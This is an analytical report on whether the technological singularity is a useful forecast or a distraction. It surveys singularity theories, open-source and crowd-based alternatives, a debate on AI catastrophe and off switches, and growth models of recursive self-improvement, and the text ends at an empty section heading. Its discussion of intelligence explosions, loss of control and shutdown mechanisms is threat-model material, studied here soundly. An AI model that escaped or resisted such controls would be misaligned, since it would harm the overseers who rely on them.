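# Is the Singularity a Useful Forecast or a Distraction from Decentralised Technological Change?

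## What "singularity" and "decentralised change" mean

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee, usually because artificial intelligence (AI) has become smarter than people. The word comes from mathematics, where the function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history, remarking to his friend Stanislaw Ulam that progress seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its present name in a 1983 magazine article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership with a 2005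 book.

Decentralised technological change comes from many people and organisations who share their work and results, with none in charge of the others. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia this way. Some writers argue that such methods are already remaking the world, so planners don't need the idea of a singularity. Others answer that AI that improves AI, controlled by a few companies, could advance faster than anything that spreads through crowds. It is hard to tell how much the two groups disagree until they specify what they mean by "singularity".

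### Three ideas under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He separated a modest core claim from a strong claim in each school, and most of the problems are with the strong claims.

Kurzweil's version of the singularity is accelerating change. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, argues that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially, because each advance supplies better tools for making the next. By his estimate, the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. After a century, the rate would be about a thousand times higher (ten doublings make 1,024), and the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its opening years.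 That figure is hard to check because progress has no agreed unit. The price of computation is easier to check, and Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), reckons that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation. Nothing in his account becomes infinite; he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a shift too radical for present minds to comprehend. He expects people to keep up by merging with their machines. The strong claim of this school is that the curves are smooth enough for forecasters to predict dates from them, and Kurzweil predicts the singularity for around 2045.

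The idea of the singularity as an event horizon comes from Vinge (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium that described "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Past forecasts of technology predicted what humans would invent, but once greater-than-human minds do the inventing, forecasters have to guess the choices of minds cleverer than their own. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had run into this problem first, when they seriously tried to extrapolate and found they couldn't see past a certain point.

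Yudkowsky explains the strong form of this claim with chess. To predict where the computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, so the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. That conclusion goes too far, because a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still sensibly bet that it will win. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist book, includes unpredictability in its definition but still allows for this kind of general prediction. It gives the example of a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger, where anybody can predict that the result will be terrible even though nobody can say when the bomb will go off. Read this way, Vinge's horizon rules out detailed forecasts but not rough ones.

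The intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers usually date to 1965, gave an argument that fits into three steps:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
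3. Those better machines can design better ones again, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good wrote that the first such machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People often drop this condition when they quote him.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in steps so that a sceptic can see which claims to dispute. He uses AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for one that surpasses that person by as much as the person surpasses a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. He allows centuries for the first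 step and decades for each of the others. He does not require intelligence to become infinite or machines to run ever faster, because he sees Good's loop as the core of the idea, whatever its speed.

The argument looks weak in two places. Even if a machine can design AI better than its makers can, each further improvement may be harder than the last, in which case the loop runs down; growth models are used to work out when that happens. The argument also assumes, as Chalmers admits, that intelligence can be compared between any two systems. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject this assumption. In their view, reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This objection is a bigger problem for Chalmers's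 scale than for the loop, which needs machines that are good at designing AI. A machine could be very good at that while failing at many other tasks.

Researchers now call the core of Good's loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable successors. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three versions by how much of the work AI has to take over. In a software explosion, AI only has to improve programs and training methods. An AI-technology explosion also requires it to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion adds chip manufacture. The software loop is the fastest because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. It could also, in principle, run inside one company, whereas a loop that includes manufacture would need suppliers and construction crews.

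### A date, a limit and a mechanism

Of the three, only accelerating change amounts to a dated forecast. If 2045 passes and life goes on much as before, Kurzweil was wrong.

Vinge's horizon is a claim about the limits of forecasting, and it is much harder to prove wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the edge and is cut off for ever from the rest of the universe, yet everything looks the same as before. If the comparison holds, life looking ordinary is not evidence either way about whether anyone has crossed the horizon.

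Good's explosion is a mechanism that would follow if a certain kind of machine existed. Researchers can look for its parts without a predicted date, for example by measuring whether AI speeds up AI research and by how much. Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but the error did not refute his argument, though it would have refuted a forecast that gave only a date.

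These writers do not keep to these divisions. In its first two pages, Vinge's paper includes a horizon beyond which prediction fails, runaway growth in intelligence and a range of years for its arrival. Yudkowsky observes that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller transistors and faster computers, straight past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person is predicting what Vinge says nobody can predict, and assuming a pace of progress that Good's loop would have exceeded long before then.

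In 2026 the debate spread beyond enthusiasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, as Shivam recounts in *AI singularity explained*. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic lectured at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October, and *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) gives his view that the world is evidently in the early stages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had complained in July, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that none of the executives then using the word had defined it. He tried several definitions, including loss of control and the merging of people with machines, and found that the world met none of them.

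Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without human help. Shivam treats recursive self-improvement as a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. "Larval" suggests a matter of degree, as does Bostrom's remark that AI shows the "first stirrings" of it. Treating it as a matter of degree seems better, because a yes-or-no test would not distinguish a laboratory in which AI does a tenth of the research from one in which it does nearly all.

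According to Transpolitica, Singularity University, a business-education company, uses the word in a weaker sense, to mean roughly what happened when digital photography displaced film. By that standard, Wikipedia's replacement of the printed encyclopaedia was also a singularity, and crowds have been producing singularities for years. The singularity and decentralised change would then no longer be alternatives, and this report's question would not arise.

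### What counts as decentralised

Even in its grander meanings, the singularity could come about through crowds. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and one of them was large computer networks together with their users. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without the pooled advice of volunteers on USENET, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought the internet was moving fastest of the projects he listed for joining human and machine intelligence, and that it might bring on the singularity before anything else did. Crowds contrast more clearly with concentrated capability, where a few organisations hold AI much stronger than anyone else can use.

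People often use several terms for decentralised work interchangeably. Crowdsourcing means giving a task to a large, open group of people, usually over the internet, instead of to chosen staff. In 2007, for example, the astronomers behind Galaxy Zoo invited anyone with a web browser to sort photographs of galaxies by shape. In crowdsourcing, the organiser sets the task and decides what happens to the answers, which may include keeping them private. In peer production, contributors choose their own tasks and share the product with each other and everyone else. Wikipedia is a familiar example, since no editor-in-chief assigns the articles.

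Software is open source if anyone may read, change and pass on its source code, the text that programmers write. The term refers to this permission, regardless of who writes the code. For example, the core of the Linux operating system is open source, and paid employees of competing companies write much of it.

An open licence extends the same permission to works of any kind. The owner gives everyone advance permission to use, copy, change and share the work on stated terms. Anyone may reprint or rewrite a Wikipedia article, even for profit, if they credit the contributors and release their own version under the same terms. A licence that only allows free copying is not open. Yudkowsky lets readers copy his page on the three schools with credit but forbids altered versions, and Vinge allows copies of his paper only if they are complete and noncommercial.

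The public domain consists of works that nobody owns, such as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Anyone may print, abridge or alter it without crediting Darwin. An open-licensed work is not in the public domain, because only a copyright holder can set conditions on copying it. A user who breaks those conditions loses the permission and infringes the copyright.

The imprint page of Kurzweil's 2024 book shows the difference between openly licensed and public-domain work. It credits a photograph of an indoor farm to a Wikimedia Commons user called Valcenteu, under a Creative Commons licence. The licence allowed the publisher to print the picture in a commercial book without paying, provided it gave credit. The page names a licence that requires only attribution, but the web address beside it leads to one that also requires anyone who adapts the picture to share the result on the same terms.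 A public-domain picture would have no licence terms to confuse. A photograph three pages after the farm is credited to the US Food and Drug Administration and probably has no owner in the United States, where work that federal employees do as part of their jobs gets no copyright.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are available for anyone to download and run. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is an example. It was not open source in the usual sense, because Meta did not release the training data and the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. People who download an open-weight model can use and adapt it, but they do not get the processing power, or compute, needed to train its successor.

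### Two questions in the title

"Useful forecast" and "distraction" sound like rival verdicts on the singularity, but they answer separate questions.

One question is whether the idea of a singularity helps people predict or make decisions. A dated forecast helps if it is more accurate than simpler guesses. A mechanism can help even without a date, by showing people what to watch. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of a singularity is reason enough to think about what form it might take and whether anyone can influence it. That is reasonable, but the same could be said of any imagined event with large enough consequences. The idea is useful when it gives planners good reason to act differently.

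The other question is whether interest in the singularity draws attention away from nearer change, such as the spread of existing AI through ordinary firms or the use of open software in public services. The answer depends on how editors, legislators and funders spend their time. Concern about one subject may crowd out the other, or it may bring new people to both. In 2010 Chalmers complained that academics mostly ignored the singularity, so it would have been odd to call it a distraction for them then. The charge is more plausible now that central bankers hear lectures about the singularity.

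The singularity can be both a useful forecast and a distraction. A finance ministry might learn from Good's argument to track how much AI research is done by AI, and revise its plans sensibly as a result. But that work might leave nobody to read the report on free software that its tax offices could have installed that year.

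## The argument that no singularity is needed

Someone could accept Good's argument about machines that design better machines and still see no reason to mention it in a plan. If people can get most of what they hope a singularity will bring by pooling their work and giving away the results, it matters much less whether the machines ever arrive. Writers have made versions of this case since the 2000s. They rarely state it in full, but a reader can put it together from their texts:

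1. Crowds can solve the problems that matter most.
2. They can solve them soon.
3. Nobody can monopolise knowledge once someone has released it.
4. So plans need no singularity.

A crowd here is any large group of people who share their work, whether or not anyone organises them. The third premise is included because, if a company could restrict access to a crowd's inventions, the crowd would have to buy them back.

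The writers draw different conclusions. The novelist Karl Schroeder thinks the singularity will come too late to matter. *The Crowdsourcing Shortcut*, a free online book, offers a substitute for it. Audrey Tang and Glen Weyl want technology to go in a different direction. A 2005 blog essay predicts that open-source programmers will bring about the singularity themselves.

### A singularity that arrives too late

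Schroeder, in *No time for the singularity*, accepts for the sake of argument that computers will exceed human intelligence within about 25 years and quickly make themselves godlike. He objects that 25 years is too long to wait, because climate change will do irreversible damage before then. He gives people about ten years to deal with it, using wind power and other technology they already have. He ends by advising his fellow science fiction writers to forget the singularity and write about the present, because "all else is distraction". Boing Boing's *Karl Schroeder* (2008) brought the essay to a wider readership that June, under a headline saying that climate change would outrun the singularity.

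This argument does not depend on crowds. The machines will arrive either after people have done the work or too late to help. Another version of the essay appeared on the environmental site Worldchanging, and Fernhout (2009) quoted it to a mailing list on peer-to-peer research in *No Time for the Singularity*. In that version, Schroeder's remedies include a worldwide moratorium on coal, which governments would have to impose.

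The argument does depend on a gap between two dates, so it could hold only for a short time. Schroeder's ten years were up by 2018. Anyone who applied his reasoning then would have concluded that the climate battle was already won or lost, and that the singularity came next, in about 15 years.

He also says that no amount of godlike thinking can reverse the irreversible. That is true by definition, but it doesn't settle which damage is irreversible. Removing carbon dioxide from the air takes a lot of energy, but thermodynamics does not rule it out. The Worldchanging version lists genetically engineered carbon-sucking trees among the miracles that people shouldn't wait for. Extinct species would have been a better example.

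Fernhout liked the essay but thought it had overlooked that what people do now may decide what kind of singularity they get. He suggested that if the United States made health care a basic right, everyone might share in the medical technology that followed; otherwise, only the wealthy would get longer lives and enhanced bodies. He offered this as a friendly addition, but it changes the essay's conclusion. If present choices can shape the singularity, people who have agreed to forget it will still affect it without considering how their choices do so.

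### A substitute built by crowds

*The Crowdsourcing Shortcut* explains its method in its fourth chapter, *Open Innovation*. Volunteers do small paid jobs on their phones, such as answering surveys, identifying pictures or cleaning up messy data, and give the fees to a cause (microtasking). The organisers pool the fees with other people's donations (crowdfunding) and spend the money on a cash prize for the best answer to a stated problem (open innovation). If the winning design is open source, anyone may build it. The book's fourth tool is social search, in which people help answer queries.

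The chapter illustrates this with a story. A cook who has lost his job to a robot is sleeping rough when a small charity gives him a shelter on wheels. A design contest brought the cost of making the shelter down to $70, and volunteers around the world funded it by doing millions of microtasks. The cook gives the shelter to an older man in an alley and stays up in a coffee shop, doing microtasks to fund more shelters.

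Most of the proposed prizes are for practical things, such as the cheapest tiny house, a nutritious powdered meal, a 3D printer that makes useful things, a medical scanner, and a virtual assistant that helps people save money or apply for college aid. People who can meet their needs cheaply depend less on having a job, and the author wants them to have the basics before they take up anything more futuristic. The list is a reasonable guess at what many people want from the future, and nothing on it requires a machine smarter than a person.

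However, the book offers little support for this shortcut. *Is This Worth Reading?*, the book's guide for new readers, says that the author left out real companies and examples, partly to avoid bias from having worked with some of them. It also says that the book is for people who already believe technology will improve very fast, and that it won't argue for that belief. The shortcut therefore assumes rapid technological progress and can't replace it.

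The funding also depends on somebody buying the microtasks, and the story is set in a city where robots have taken the cook's job and many others. Identifying pictures and cleaning data are obvious jobs for machines too. If machines did them more cheaply, the fees would disappear just as more people needed shelters. Prizes are limited because the organiser must be able to define a winning entry in advance, which is easy for a $70 shelter but much harder for an end to ageing.

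### What released knowledge can do

The book says little about why companies wouldn't capture the gains. McGill tries to explain why in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a futurist think tank. McGill argues that tyranny depends on controlling information, and that the internet has ended that control much as the printing press ended the Church's. Companies have tried for years to stop people copying music, but anyone seriously interested can get round the locks.

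Competition drives the rest of the change. Suppose a robot costs as much as employing one worker for a year. It works three shifts, so it does the work of three people, and the first company to use it can undercut all the others. The others must adopt robots too or go out of business, and prices fall. Eventually a firm finds it cheaper to put a small factory in every home and sell only the designs. Free designs then pull down the price of paid ones. A company might try to lock its home factories, but if even one unlocked factory could copy itself, its copies would soon spread around the world.

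Most of the argument depends on that last machine. Copying a song costs next to nothing because the listener already owns a computer to play it on, but someone who copies the design of a computer chip still needs a chip factory. A company that owned the only factories could publish every design and keep its customers. McGill avoids this problem by imagining a factory that copies itself, so that having the design would be enough. Without such a machine, free information weakens a monopoly only if the monopoly depended on information being scarce.

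The premise also covers only knowledge that someone has released. A company that sells people the use of its best design but keeps the design on its own computers has not released it, so McGill's argument depends on the design leaking.

In *Open the Future*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2004) makes the more careful claim that monopolies are "less likely to form" when everyone understands the products that companies make. The essay is his response to Bill Joy, an engineer he had debated in 2000, who wanted an international regime to control AI and nanotechnology. He argues that controls would drive the work into secret agencies and large corporations, whereas if developers published it, millions of people could look for flaws and work on defences. He imagines air monitors that watch for a germ attack and send their readings to home computers across the country, which could check them faster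 than a few overloaded supercomputers. He also asks public institutions to use open software, and governments to put the research they pay for into the public domain. He hopes these measures would lead to an "open singularity", not that they would replace a singularity.

Cascio grants that terrorists would read the published work too, but he is betting that defenders would benefit more because there are far more of them. That is plausible for software, where programmers who find a flaw can send the fix to every machine within hours. But a vaccine needs factories and nurses as well as a formula, so a defence against germs would face the same problem as McGill's designs.

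Cascio thinks competition for power is the main force pushing towards a singularity, and that no country will accept a ban because none will risk falling behind. He uses this fear as an argument against treaties but overlooks that it also counts against openness, since a country afraid of falling behind has just as strong a reason not to publish its work.

Tang, a free-software programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister in 2016, supports decentralisation but adds a warning. In *Democratization*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Tang (2026) considers a country that has its own powerful servers but runs models whose values and rules come from Silicon Valley or Beijing. She says the country has only received the terminals of a central authority and may be worse off, because the authority can now collect data locally. If she is right, distributing machines is not enough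 to distribute power, and the premise about monopoly has to cover models and the rules for governing them as well as knowledge.

### Plurality as a rival direction

In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang use "plurality" to mean technology that helps people work together across their social differences. Weyl, a political economist, and Tang wrote the book in the open on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and put it in the public domain. Volunteers have translated it into more than a dozen languages.

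Weyl and Tang think the singularity is a bad goal, whenever it might come. Tang has said that in a singularity only the connections between a few individuals would still matter, whereas plurality strengthens everybody's. No forecast can refute that preference, but there is little point in recommending a direction that people will have no chance to take. Liron Shapira pressed Tang on this in January 2026 on Doom Debates, his show about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity. He did not object to plurality as an ideal but doubted that there would be time for it.

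They agreed more than a listener might expect. Tang accepted that a city block full of computers could surpass everyone alive in 2025 put together. She found it plausible that each version of an AI model could write the next, faster and faster, until dozens had appeared in a week. People in this debate call that "foom", and she described herself as a "foomer bloomer", someone who expects it and hopes it will turn out well. By her slogan "we, the people, are already the superintelligence", she means that people working together, with AI to help them, can become wiser quickly enough to keep up. She isn't denying that something greater is on the way.

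Shapira could not see how human brains would keep up with a machine that changed completely in a week. Tang answered with an argument from the historian Yuval Harari. Farmers move thousands of times faster than rice grows, yet the crops domesticated the farmers, who now spend their days looking after them. So a slow kind of life can do well beside a fast one. Shapira replied that modern apples are very different from the original ones, and that people would drop the seeds and DNA altogether if they learned to print the fruit. The analogy seems to favour him, because the crops that prospered were the ones farmers found useful, and farmers cleared many other plants to make room for them.

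Tang accepted part of this. She argued that anything that optimises for one quality, such as the taste of an apple, will sacrifice the rest, so she wants AI designed to be good enough on each measure. Shapira expected companies to keep selling systems that maximise whatever the customer asks for, as social media companies already do with attention. Tang proposed regulation that would let people take their contacts to a rival network, as they keep their telephone number when they change phone company. Networks would then have to keep their users satisfied. Shapira put the chance of Tang's movement reforming social media at 15%, and said that success there would still be a long way from reforming AI.

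He thought governments would probably get such rules right given a century of trial and error, but an intelligence explosion might not allow a second attempt. Tang expects the harm to start small and local, so that people can learn from minor incidents before a major one, and she points out that Taiwan began preparing for the next epidemic straight after SARS. This is her best reply, but it works only if the minor incidents resemble the major one. Taiwan learned a lot from its campaign against fraudulent advertisements about checking who is behind an advertisement, but it is less clear what anyone learned from it about controlling a system that rewrites itself.

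Tang refused to estimate the chance of catastrophe. She said researchers can't see well enough inside current models to narrow the range from 0% to 100%. Shapira objected that people can still rule out some answers, and that one in a million is obviously too low. Tang wouldn't agree even that the chance was above 1%, although she put the chance of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50%. Her refusal weakens her own case more than his, because if nobody can narrow the range, nobody can say that plurality will be quick enough. To her credit, she doesn't claim that it will be. She hopes researchers will develop AI designs that people can inspect, and said "we're certainly doomed" if humanity proved too divided to switch to them.

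Tang also said that arguing about when the singularity will come isn't useful, comparing it to a pandemic, which a country should prepare for whether it is due in five years or fifty. She is right about when to start, but the date still affects what to do first. Shapira wanted governments to build an off switch into AI chips. Tang compared this to planning a stop button for every refrigerator before anyone had replaced the coolant that was destroying the ozone layer. She thought the policy defensible but improbable, and preferred to invest in measurement and in the new designs. Putting those first makes sense if there are fifty years to spare, but if there are only six months, the new designs might not be ready and the switch might be all that anyone could build. Plurality was meant to draw attention away from the singularity, but Tang's own priorities depend on roughly when it will come.

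### Crowds as a route to the singularity

*The Open Source Singularity* (2005), a personal blog essay, starts from the idea that a singularity happens when technology speeds up its own development. It argues that an open-source singularity may come before any other kind, because open-source software reaches users faster than anything else and takes in improvements from more people.

The author argues that companies have more money because their customers pay, while open-source programmers are freer because anyone may change anything and combine it with anything else. He or she suspects that this freedom will be the bigger advantage in the long run, because better programming tools make each improvement cheaper, so money should matter less and less. The outcome matters because a proprietary singularity would probably happen inside one company and leave it with enormous wealth and power. The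 author advises readers to write free tools that make it easier to write free tools, and argues that Ruby on Rails, a kit for building websites, would do more to bring the singularity closer than an ambitious AI project.

The weak point is that companies can use the free tools too. The essay acknowledges this, observing that programmers can use open-source applications to create proprietary ones. A company can take most of what the crowd makes, add its own money and keep the result, while the crowd has no such access to the company's work. Cheaper improvement helps both sides, but it closes the gap only if money stops mattering. The essay expresses hope for technologies that help open-source developers more than they help companies, but doesn't identify any.

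Keith (2010), a former Microsoft employee, argued in *Open Letter to Ray Kurzweil* that people could have had all the benefits of the singularity years earlier if they had started projects like Wikipedia in 1991 instead of 2001, since the technology was already there. He compared AI researchers to 1,000 people writing 200 separate encyclopaedias in groups of five instead of writing one together, and said that computer vision alone had more than 200 separate bodies of code. Kurzweil replied that open and proprietary software would coexist, and that the open-source movement and the exponential fall in the price of computing would together deliver abundance.

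A commenter named Miley rightly objected that Wikipedia's volunteers pool existing knowledge, whereas AI researchers are trying to make something with very little precedent. Miley thought Linux was a closer parallel. Keith granted the difference but stood by the comparison, and pointed out that neural-network programs only a few hundred lines long had existed for decades. But when nobody knows which approach will work, 200 separate attempts may be more useful than one big one. Merging them becomes useful after somebody has found the right approach.

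In 1993 Vinge listed computer networks and their users among his routes to the singularity, and by 2012 he thought this route was the one most obviously succeeding. He later endorsed a book by Thomas Malone of MIT on how people and computers can think together on a large scale, writing that the combination had "enormous potential". Vinge (2010) still called the singularity the most likely outcome for the fairly near future, barring a catastrophe, so none of this was a retreat from his earlier view.

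This is awkward for *The Crowdsourcing Shortcut*. If crowds can improve technology enough to build a utopia, they can probably also improve their own tools, and better tools will speed up the next round of improvements. *The Open Source Singularity* describes this same feedback. The shortcut would then become the singularity it was meant to replace. A crowd could avoid this by keeping to shelters and powdered meals, which don't help anybody invent faster. But the chapter also suggests prizes for 3D printers, virtual assistants and even AI projects with lofty goals. Some of those would speed up invention, so a more ambitious shortcut is harder to distinguish from a singularity.

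### Relying on a singularity and allowing for one

The writers lean on different parts of the argument:

| | Must crowds be able to solve the big problems? | Does timing matter? | Must released knowledge escape monopoly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder | No | Yes: the climate deadline must come before the singularity | No |
| *The Crowdsourcing Shortcut* | Yes | Yes: the benefits must come early | Yes, or companies will capture the prize designs |
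| McGill, for IEET | Partly: robots and greedy companies do much of the work | Less, since the change is coming anyway | Yes |
| Weyl and Tang | Yes, with AI to help them | Yes: people must coordinate before AI outruns them | Yes, and people must share control of the models too |
| *The Open Source Singularity* | Only the problem of improving software | Yes: open source must get there first | Yes |

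Even if all three premises are true, "plans need no singularity" could mean either that plans need not rely on a singularity for help or that they need not allow for one at all. A family may sensibly leave a possible inheritance out of its budget, but it would be foolish to ignore a possible flood. The premises support the first meaning, because if crowds can deal with poverty and disease soon, nobody has to wait for a machine to do it. They don't support the second, because the crowds' success wouldn't stop a company from building a machine that changed everything else.

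McGill's essay shows how easily the two can be confused. Near the end, McGill writes that people could make the world a paradise "without ever having a singularity", and regrets that they would rather wait for a saviour. A little earlier, McGill says that the singularity will come either way, and that every path that avoids destruction leads to it. These claims are consistent, since something can be both unnecessary and unavoidable. But anyone who believes the singularity is unavoidable should plan for it, and McGill does, urging readers to vote and to support life-saving research so that fewer people die before it comes.

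The stronger conclusion also requires either that the singularity won't come within the period of the plan or that it wouldn't change what the planner should do. Schroeder uses his two dates to argue for something like this, but Tang accepts that a rapid takeoff is possible and won't say how likely it is, so she can't rule one out.

Vinge expected a singularity, but his *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* describes a world in which software never catches up with hardware and strong AI never arrives. He called the early years of that world the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined elderly nerds in care homes in 2040 asking what had happened to the singularity.

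## What growth models say about self-improving AI and large crowds

Good's self-improving machines and the free tools of *The Open Source Singularity* depend on the same kind of loop, which may speed up or slow down. Economists can work out which will happen with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on it for AI, and the equation also applies to a crowd.

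### One equation for both sides

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software quality, which here means how much research a fixed set of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. R is research effort by people or machines, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double growth, because researchers repeat one another's work.

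The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of S halves the growth that the same effort produces. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from the web pages that companies use to train their models. This improved the models, but the gain can't be repeated.

Now suppose that AI takes over the research and the company buys no more chips. R rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate varies as S^(λ−β), which increases with S only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.

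If λ = 1, r = 2 and the first doubling lasts 12 months, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, so the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. The curve has a singularity there in the mathematician's sense, like 1/x at zero. No real software becomes infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying before month 41. But by month 36 the software would already be about 68 times as good as at the start.

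If r = 0.7, successive doublings take 12, 16 and 22 months, so progress slows. Without hiring anyone or buying chips, the company would still have software about five times as good after three years and 33 times as good after ten. Software could therefore improve a lot without an explosion.

### A crowd in the equation

In the equation, a larger crowd means a larger R. Having ten times as many contributors multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ, which is 10 at λ = 1 but only about 3 at λ = 0.5. This one-time increase fades because ideas keep getting harder to find while the crowd stays the same size.

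Suppose a crowd starts with ten times the research effort of the self-improving AI in the r = 2 example, and with the same software. The crowd's doublings take 1.7 months, 2.4 months, 3.4 months and so on. It stays ahead until month 37, when the AI catches up and both have made the software 100 times as good. The crowd's next doubling takes 17 months, while the AI's takes about five weeks. Starting with a hundred times the AI's effort, instead of ten, would keep the crowd ahead for less than four more months.

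So a planner who only cares about the next three years might sensibly bet on the crowd, even if r is well above 1. Tadepalli explains why that bet fails over a longer period by comparing efficiency gains to population growth. Each gain adds more AI researchers, whereas a fixed population of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth.

A crowd's progress could also compound if the crowd kept recruiting. If its membership doubled every year and r = 2, the software would double twice a year. The growth rate would stay constant, though, rather than rise. To sustain it, a project that began with 10,000 people would need everyone on Earth within 20 years.

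Better tools are a more promising way, and the one *The Open Source Singularity* describes. Suppose research effort rises as S^φ, where φ (phi) measures how much of each improvement comes back as extra effort. For AI that does all of the research, φ is 1. For programmers with better tools it is lower, because they still have to think and argue at human speed. The loop accelerates only if φ × r is above 1. With r = 2, each doubling of the software would have to make every contributor more than 41% more productive, which would be hard to achieve with a kit for building websites.

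The crowd could also run open-weight AI models on its own chips and let them do the research. It would then have the same self-improvement loop as a company, and its starting position would depend on how many chips its members could gather.

These models treat research effort as a single number, so enough beginners can match any expert. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection counts against both large crowds and a company that hopes to make up for mediocre AI by running millions of copies.

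### How large r is

Nobody can directly observe the effect of r while people still do most of the research. Researchers usually estimate it from a period when research effort and software quality both grew fairly steadily, dividing the growth rate of software quality by that of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency, the work AI does per unit of compute on a fixed task, grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives r = 1.07.

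Forethought published two papers on a software intelligence explosion in 2025. In one, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4. The other, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), used a central value of 1.2. Tadepalli lists these beside estimates from computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and from computer vision and language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last two columns below apply the worked example to each central estimate, with λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

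| Estimate | Central r | Range | First three doublings (months) | Time until the curve goes vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 12, 13.8, 15.9 | Never |
| Tadepalli, cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 12, 11.5, 11.0 | 23 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 9 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 12, 10.4, 9.0 | 7.5 years |
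| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 12, 8.7, 6.2 | 3.6 years |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. How far r exceeds 1 also matters, which people can overlook when they argue about whether it does. An r of 1.07 would in principle produce an explosion, but for the first few years it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

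Davidson and Houlden guess that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. To show what larger gains might mean, they cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold improvement could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

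Tadepalli tried 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs and got an explosion in 49% of them. He warns that this figure isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more useful result is that knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the calculation. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

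### Whether harder ideas stop the loop

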